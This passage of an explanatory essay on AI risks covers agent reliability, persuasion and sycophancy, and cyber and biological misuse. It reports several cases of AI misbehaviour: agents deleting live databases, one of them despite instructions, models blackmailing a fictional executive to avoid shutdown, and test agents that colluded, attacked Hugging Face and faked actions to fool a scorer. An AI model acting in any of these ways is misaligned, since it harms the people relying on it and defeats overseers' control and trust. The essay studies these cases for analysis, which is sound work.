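The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines what follows if an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task. The agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long. For example, an agent that completes half of all tasks that take a person 70 hours would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about one hour.

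Error recovery greatly improves these odds. If an agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an unrepaired error rises from 37% to 90%. Agents were getting better at adapting to their mistakes in early 2025, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation group METR. But an agent can't recover a payment sent to the wrong account if the recipient has spent the money.

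Correlation between failures at different steps also changes how many tasks an agent completes. Suppose half of all tasks are so easy that the agent never fails, while in the other half it fails at 2% of steps. Its average success rate at the first step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks rather than the 37% expected if failures were independent, because the failures cluster in the hard tasks. But correlated errors make a second opinion less useful. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1%, while two copies of the same model may miss the same 10%.

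The mixture of easy and hard tasks has caused some confusion about whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In the example, the failure rate among surviving tasks drops from 1% at the start to about 0.2% after 100 steps, but only because most of the hard tasks have already failed. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded from later analysis of METR's data that failure rates probably do fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show this, because differences between tasks can produce the same curves.

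Running each task twice helps distinguish the two explanations. If all 100-step tasks were equally hard and the agent completed 57% of them, both runs would succeed 32% of the time. In the example, both succeed 51% of the time. Zhao applied a more general version of this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For five leading models in an older data release, the evidence was against a falling rate. Results from the newer release were mixed, and the test relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. An hour of work without errors is therefore not yet a good reason to stop supervising an agent.

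### Benchmark scores and reliability

A benchmark score is usually an average, which can hide how inconsistent an agent is. Two agents might both score 80%, one by always succeeding at 80% of tasks and always failing at the rest, and the other by having an 80% chance of success at every task. If each task is tried five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks, and the second on only about 33%. The first is much easier to use safely, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

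Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured such differences in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 questions in GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. For one of their 12 measures, they scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaged the scores over all tasks. The first agent above would score 1 and the second 0.36.

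Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents became better at estimating their own chance of success and broke fewer rules, but their consistency improved little. They usually handled tool failures, but rewording a request still made many of them do worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

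Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and stronger models have appeared since. A capable enough agent would also be consistent. One with a 99% chance of success on each task would score 0.96 for consistency, but a hospital or bank that gave it 1,000 tasks a day would still have about ten failures a day, and the average success rate doesn't measure how severe they would be.

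### An agent that deleted a company's data

On 24 April 2026, a single failure by an AI coding agent led to a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, according to the AI Incident Database report *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026). The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the company's live data and its backups.

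TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent had access to a token with very broad permissions, and the cloud provider, Railway, let a single command erase everything without confirmation. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and added safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware.

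A car rental database is not critical infrastructure, but the same combination of an overconfident agent and excessive permissions could occur in a hospital. In a similar case earlier, in 2025, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Accidents and broken products

Alignment and ethics researchers described this hazard separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. It lists research problems including wrong objectives, harmful side effects and data unlike the training data. The Epic model had a wrong objective, and the PocketOS deletion was a side effect.

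"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its problems with an imaginary cleaning robot, whereas Raji and colleagues examined 283 real failures from 2012 to 2021. Better engineering could fix the causes of some of these failures, such as faulty data or a missing safety feature. Others involved tasks that no system could do, such as inferring criminality from a face. A better objective, which an alignment researcher would look for, cannot fix a product built for such a task, so the remedy is to take it off the market. Raji and colleagues also considered fears of uncontrollable AI extremely premature, since those fears depend on the assumption that the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated goal.

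That objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now. The PocketOS agent, for example, was competent enough to carry out a bad plan without error. The objection also applies poorly to the 2016 list, which includes systems that fail on unfamiliar data, the sort of product Raji and colleagues criticize. By 2024, official reports had begun to combine the two approaches. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) included a taxonomy of functionality problems in its chapter on malfunctions.

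Security researchers worry about attackers, who can cause failures on purpose, for instance by fooling facial recognition with a printed mask. Many of the precautions against accidental failures also apply to attacks, since a thief could have used PocketOS's token as easily as the agent did. Ethics researchers also ask who is harmed by the errors. In Michigan and Idaho, the errors harmed people who depended on the state for money or care and had little means of challenging it.

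### Does unreliability rank high?

Experts rank unreliability lower than these cases might suggest. In the Delphi study, overreliance ranked eighth among the panel's concerns and 20th in severity, and no category for malfunctioning systems reached the top five of either list.

The severity scale may explain part of the gap. A harm that is certain to be "substantial" scores 3.0, while a risk with equal chances of being "minor" and "catastrophic" scores 3.5. An expert may worry more about the certain harm and still rate it less severe. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy, but had no separate entry for doctors who lose their skills by relying on software. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts' concerns may reflect things the scale did not measure, or risks outside their own specialism, whose severity they did not rate.

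The answer also depends on what counts as unreliability. The fifth most severe risk, false information, covers AI systems that inadvertently mislead people, which is also a reliability failure. The public seems more worried than the experts. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

### Testing, reporting and liability

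Staged deployment is probably the cheapest remedy. A hospital can run a new model for some months before showing doctors its alerts, and compare its scores with what happens to patients. This would very likely have exposed the first Epic model's flaws. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum standards for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot, and stricter ones if nobody will review its actions. Pilots are much less likely to reveal rare failures. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

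Independent testing stops developers from choosing a measure that makes their model look good, but the sepsis results show that findings from one hospital may not hold at another. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each institution test the model locally. Small hospitals may lack the staff to do this, which is a good reason to set up regional testing centres.

Incident reports let others learn from a failure if they are accurate. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, although the cloud provider Railway recovered the data. Public incident databases such as the OECD's rely heavily on press coverage. In aviation and road safety, investigators can examine the evidence themselves. Raji and colleagues cite the US National Transportation Safety Board's work on self-driving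 car crashes as a precedent.

None of these measures removes the incentive to release a product too early, which is the economists' main concern. A developer that delays for safety bears the cost of the delay, while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose an early release earns a company $10 million and causes $30 million of expected harm to others. The company gains from releasing early unless it expects to pay for at least a third of the harm. Liability can make it pay. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also already act against misleading claims about a product without proving intent. But victims first have to show that the system failed. When people in Idaho asked how the state had calculated their support, officials called the formula a trade secret and disclosed it only after a class action.

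## Manipulation and persuasion by AI

An AI system built to change people's minds can also do harm when it works as intended. Researchers in ethics, safety and security all worry about this, but they often focus on different sources of harm: a propagandist, a company that profits from attention, or the AI system itself.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Suppose a town is voting on a school tax, and a chatbot sends a resident messages supporting it. Messages that correctly explain that the tax would cost her £80 a year and pay for 12 teachers are persuasion, because they give her reasons she can check and weigh. Messages that falsely claim the school will close without the tax are deception. Messages that arrive late at night and warn that her neighbours will blame her are manipulation, which exploits a weakness in someone's judgement and doesn't need a false statement.

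The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is blurry. A true fact can mislead if it distracts from a more important one, and an emotional appeal can draw attention to a good reason. Most experiments measure something simpler, namely how far people's opinions move and how many of the AI's claims are false.

AI can influence people by three main routes:

| Source of the influence | Example | Who studies it most |
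|---|---|---|
| People using AI to influence others | A campaign's chatbot texts voters | Political scientists, security researchers, ethics researchers |
| Training or business incentives that reward pleasing users | A chatbot praises a user's bad plan | Ethics and alignment researchers, economists |
| An AI system's own goals | A system talks its overseers out of correcting it | Alignment researchers |

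The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues divided these routes among several categories. It classed a system's own ability to persuade and manipulate as a "dangerous capability", separately from false information and influence campaigns.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. On average, their opinions moved about 9 points more than those of people who had no such conversation.

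Tailoring arguments to each person's psychology, which many people had feared AI would do, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The size of the model mattered more, with ten times as much training computation adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

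This later training doesn't require a large laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a person's mind most, then sent the person that reply. The method raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, and it worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. But only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others, perhaps because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to explain the added persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate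 information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), which puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice below one point. The effect was strongest among people who initially opposed the candidate. The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, on which people probably had weaker opinions. Experiments in Canada and Poland also found significant effects. In all three countries,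 models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although they were instructed to stick to facts.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Conversations with four models raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, since a typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the AI and the video lasted a minute at most. Chen and colleagues also found that instructing GPT-4.1 to supply facts made it less persuasive, so that instruction doesn't increase persuasion in every model.

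### Against professionals, and in action

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

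The AI's advantage came from how much it said. Without restrictions, it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had by then received about eight hours of coaching. Participants were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

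A chatbot that is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had 14,779 British adults talk to a chatbot and then offered them a real petition to sign. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the version told to supply facts gained the fewest. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So even a chatbot that changes no opinions could help a campaign by getting its supporters to act.

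### Flattery and companionship

Those chatbots all had a position to defend, whereas a chatbot without one may instead push people further towards what they already think. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT and called it "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher also quoted there, worries that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

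Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement, so training can make a chatbot flatter its users even if no developer intends it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and partly blamed its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, which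 gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

This kind of influence may not show up in an average. Suppose half of a group starts at 40 on a 100-point scale and the other half at 60, and flattery moves everyone five points away from the middle. The average stays at 50, but the gap between the two halves grows from 20 points to 30.

Companies that make companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, have an even stronger incentive to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about two-fifths of cases, the app answered the user's goodbye with a guilt trip, a hint of something the user would miss, or a similar tactic. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity after the goodbye, such as sending messages, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase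 better than enjoyment did. These tactics are manipulation in the strict sense, even when the app says nothing false.

The longer-term effects are less clear. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks, and those who used it most reported more loneliness and dependence. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

### Systems with goals of their own

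There is much less evidence that AI systems manipulate people for their own purposes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether models could change the opinion of a voter simulated by another AI model, and nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. This doesn't show that they could do the same to a person, or that they would try without instructions.

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, models from several companies threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to stop him from shutting them down. That was blackmail rather than persuasion, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options.

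Alignment researchers take the possibility seriously because a system trying to avoid correction might only have to persuade the few people who audit it, while a campaign has to reach many thousands of voters. These auditors would be harder to fool than survey participants, but they would also spend far more than nine minutes reading what the system writes.

### From a conversation to an election

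The effect on an election depends on how many voters the AI reaches. If it shifts the vote by 3 points among 2% of voters, the total moves by

0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points.

This assumes that three in every 100 people reached change their vote. The experiments on support for Harris and Trump measured preferences on a scale, and someone who moves from 20 to 23 will probably still vote the same way.

In a state with 6 million voters, 0.06 points is 3,600 people. If they all switch from one leading candidate to the other, the margin changes by 7,200 votes. Most of that effect would fade if the conversations took place long before the election. In the American experiment, about a third remained after a month, which would reduce the change in the margin to 2,400 votes. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contests with debaters and canvassers five to ten months later,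 the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. At that rate, about 1,060 votes would remain.

George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million, so even 1,060 votes could have changed the result. But elections that close are extremely rare. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by almost 12,000 votes out of 5 million, and the full 0.06-point shift would have changed that margin by only 6,000. Opposing campaigns can also use chatbots, which could offset some of the effect.

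Campaigns would find it hard to reach people this way, because few voters would choose to spend ten minutes debating politics with a campaign's chatbot. The participants in these experiments were paid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. For $1 million, a campaign would persuade about 13,500 to 20,800 people with AI and 10,000 with traditional methods, a useful gain but not one that would transform politics.

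General-purpose assistants already have the audience that campaigns lack. According to Pew figures reported by NPR, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, or about a fifth of all adults. If a slant in the answers shifted the vote among a fifth of voters by half a point, the total would shift by 0.1 points, more than in the campaign example. This could happen without anyone planning it, since a model can pick up a slant from its training data.

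### The 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections were using AI to hold text conversations with voters, thousands of them in a day, mostly to learn what voters cared about but sometimes to change their minds. One of the candidates, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but thought the technology would help voters feel heard.

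Voters also consulted chatbots on their own initiative, often about local races that got little news coverage. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Someone given the wrong polling date could miss the vote even if the chatbot didn't change their opinion.

These reports show that people used AI, but not how many votes it changed. To find out, a campaign would have to withhold messages from a random group of voters, then compare their turnout and opinions with those of voters who received them.

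### Are the fears exaggerated?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but there was already far more of it than most people would ever look at. Its influence is limited by demand, which comes mainly from a small group of people who already distrust the mainstream media. Better fakes wouldn't matter much, because crude ones already work on people who want to believe them. Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that personalised messages would be much more effective.

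The later experiments largely support the sceptics on personalisation, and the rapid fading of AI's effects also supports their case. But their argument about demand is stronger for fake articles than for conversations. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a short message it had written. People also choose to go to chatbots for answers, including people who would never visit a conspiracy site. The sceptics are probably right that campaign chatbots won't swing many elections. Their case against worrying about the assistants that people consult every day is weaker, because small effects could build up and nobody has run an experiment lasting years.

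A more optimistic objection is that voters are supposed to be persuaded by facts. If a chatbot is more accurate than the advertisement it replaces, voters may end up better informed. That depends on the model, because in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

### What to regulate

Most researchers would like chatbots to be accurate and open about what they are. They agree less about what the law should require, partly because political persuasion is legal and valuable. If a canvasser may use true facts to win votes, it's hard to explain why a chatbot may not, and a ban would hurt small charities that can't afford canvassers. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material because it probably violated freedom of speech. The EU's AI Act is narrower and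 prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, while ordinary persuasion remains legal.

Disclosure rules are easier to agree on. Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require that people know when they are talking to AI and that developers disclose what they trained a model to do. But disclosure may not protect people much. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still persuaded them. People have a good claim to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't make them harder to persuade.

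The harder disagreement is about whom to regulate. Rules for users can bind a registered campaign but not a foreign intelligence service. Platforms can make it harder for manipulators to reach people by removing fake accounts, but some ethics researchers don't want technology companies to have more control over political speech. Rules for models could require developers to test for flattery and false claims before release. These rules would not stop someone who retrains a small open model, and they could give developers more influence over which positions a chatbot will argue for. Alignment researchers still have the strongest reason to start with rules for models, because neither campaign law nor account checks would stop a system from manipulating its own overseers.

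## Cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse

Weapons and cyberattacks together were the Delphi panel's most common top concern, but the evidence on the two differs greatly. Cyberattacks happen every day, so security agencies can observe how AI changes them. Researchers have to judge the danger of AI-assisted biological or chemical attacks from tests, because no major one has happened.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

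Most criminals attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend. Suppose an attempted break-in takes £500 of skilled work, and one attempt in 200 brings in £20,000. The average return is £100, so the attacker loses £400 per attempt. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for £5, the attacker makes an average profit of £95, and small firms that weren't worth attacking become targets. The method doesn't have to be new or more likely to work. But ordinary precautions can still make the attacks unprofitable. If they cut the success rate to one in 5,000, the average return falls to £4, which is less than the £5 cost of an attempt.

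AI could also give defenders less time to fix flaws. A company that installs software updates within two weeks is fairly safe if attackers need a month to exploit a newly announced flaw. If AI lets them do it in a day, the company is exposed for up to 13 days. AI also lets people attempt attacks they lack the skill to do alone, though experts benefit as well. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by The Record, expects "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" with AI tools to find and exploit flaws on a large scale.

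Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Finding more flaws should eventually make software safer, but somebody has to fix each one and every user has to install the fix. Whitehouse warns organisations to prepare for a "patch wave".

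Attackers probably have the advantage for now. Whitehouse's colleague David Chismon argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an agent crashes someone else's computer, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital network causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. In the long term, the NCSC hopes some AI agents will search for weaknesses while others repel attacks as they happen, according to Futurescot.

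### Starting from the attacker or from the model

Security researchers usually begin with who might attack, what they want and the easiest way to get it. AI matters in this analysis if it makes an attack easier. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) accordingly predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Starting with the attacker keeps attention on likely attacks, since a gang that wants a ransom will use a stolen password even if it has advanced AI.

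Alignment researchers more often begin with what a model can do and then ask who might use that ability, including the model itself. They have few past cases of hostile AI to study, and a developer must make the decision about releasing a model before outsiders can misuse it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests capabilities in this way. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had also broken into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they succeeded in every completed run, which for GPT-6.2 Astra meant all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had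 failed every time. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, so a criminal using the public versions might get much less help.

### The rise in cyberattacks since September

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) concerns automated hacking software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. Attackers were combining this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). One such program was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

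The tools were quick, thorough and cheap, as in the £5 example, but the NCSC thought they gave their users no ability that a typical attacker lacked. It found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited. The tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

The rise in attacks was recent. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The size of the rise is harder to judge, because an agency mostly hears about attacks that victims notice. Noisy tools may be overrepresented in the attacks it sees, and its judgement about prevention can't cover undetected attacks.

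Attacks that good practice could prevent still succeed against organisations that neglect it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The judgement that good practice could prevent attacks may also become outdated quickly, since it describes what attackers did this autumn with cheap tools. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addressed the rapid progress of leading models and described a changed risk for every organisation.

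### A biology trial and an official warning

The best experiment on biological misuse found no clear effect of AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

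Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

Other results were less reassuring. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

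Casper and Mindermann sound far more worried. They report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse based on their tests, and that other developers are close to releasing similarly capable models for anyone to download. They think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years".

The trial and the warning are compatible. The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The developer could not rule out a high risk, which does not mean that the risk is high. The warning also concerns newer models and includes people who have more training than the volunteers and so might notice a wrong answer and ask a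 better question.

Modest help could still matter if the harm is large enough. If 1,000 people a year tried to make a dangerous pathogen and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, there would be one success every ten years on average. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, there would be one about every seven years, and if it made success 2.62 times as likely, one about every four years. The trial's results don't distinguish either increase from no effect. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and help with one task may not carry over to a whole project.

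The trial also provides little evidence about chemical weapons. A poison doesn't spread from person to person as a virus can, so the harm depends more on how much an attacker can make and deliver. A chatbot's advice may do less to increase that amount.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. No outsider had asked them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident for METR, a safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

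The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined in. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of them stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their answers without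 trying to evade it.

A security researcher would see a failure of containment. The agents should not have been able to communicate or reach the internet, and they found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of these cases involved similarly basic weaknesses.

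An alignment researcher would see agents pursuing a passing grade instead of the task their developer intended. The agents' written reasoning showed they knew the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assignment. At least 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked actions, though these were small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. The agents would hardly have appeared on a list of likely adversaries, because they had no grievance against Hugging Face and no financial motive.

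Both diagnoses are right, and fixing only one problem would leave the other. Better containment might stop these agents, but they would still have a reason to look for the next gap. OpenAI had already discovered agents misusing its internal software in early July. It paused some tests, dealt with one flaw and erased the agents' messages, but new agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Even if agents behaved better, a human could still steal exposed credentials.

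By agreement, the investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

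### Where agreement stops

Nearly everyone in these fields wants fewer attacks, but they disagree about open-weight models. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, and note that users can remove their safeguards. If that gap holds, an open model could match the December break-in results between March and December 2027. Criminals and defenders would both then have that ability. Some people also value open models as a check on concentrated power.

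The autumn attacks don't settle this dispute, because the attackers used both cheap open models and commercial ones to which they had bought illegal access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on closed models. Restrictions would probably do more to delay attackers than to stop them. In cybersecurity, even a few months' delay is useful if organisations spend it fixing flaws. In biology, where defences can take years, the same delay would help less. One compromise is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and Mindermann call this the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release.

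Access for researchers is a second source of disagreement. METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI chose the scope of the Hugging Face investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A commenter in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the law to require investigations of serious incidents that are as independent as American transport accident inquiries.

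Companies have some good reasons to limit access, since a full account of an attack could help the next attacker and reveal trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues also worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, which is an argument for making investigations compulsory. Safeguards can also hinder researchers. The investigators' AI tools initially ran into filters meant to stop hackers, and OpenAI had to provide a version without the filters.

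The remaining dispute is about how to divide money between prevention and resilience. Prevention means trying to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, for example by making models refuse harmful requests or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Resilience limits the damage when prevention fails, through backups, rapid patching or stocks of protective equipment. Casper and Mindermann made resilience a separate research priority in 2026 because growing misuse had exposed gaps in prevention, and the NCSC has called for urgent investment in resilience.

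The best balance between prevention and resilience differs between cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse. A company can often recover from a cyberattack, and attacks are too common to prevent entirely, so money spent on resilience will probably pay off soon. A single engineered pandemic could kill millions, which makes prevention worth paying for even if it works only some of the time. Different organizations also pay for each approach. A few AI developers can build safeguards into their models, while every hospital, water company and small business has to pay for its own backups and repairs.

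## Autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments that fear AI-assisted attacks also want AI for their own armed forces. The Delphi study doesn't show how many experts worry about this, because it put autonomous weapons in the same category as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Better evidence comes from a survey of researchers, more than a decade of campaigning and diplomacy, and a lawsuit.

### Weapons, target lists and command systems

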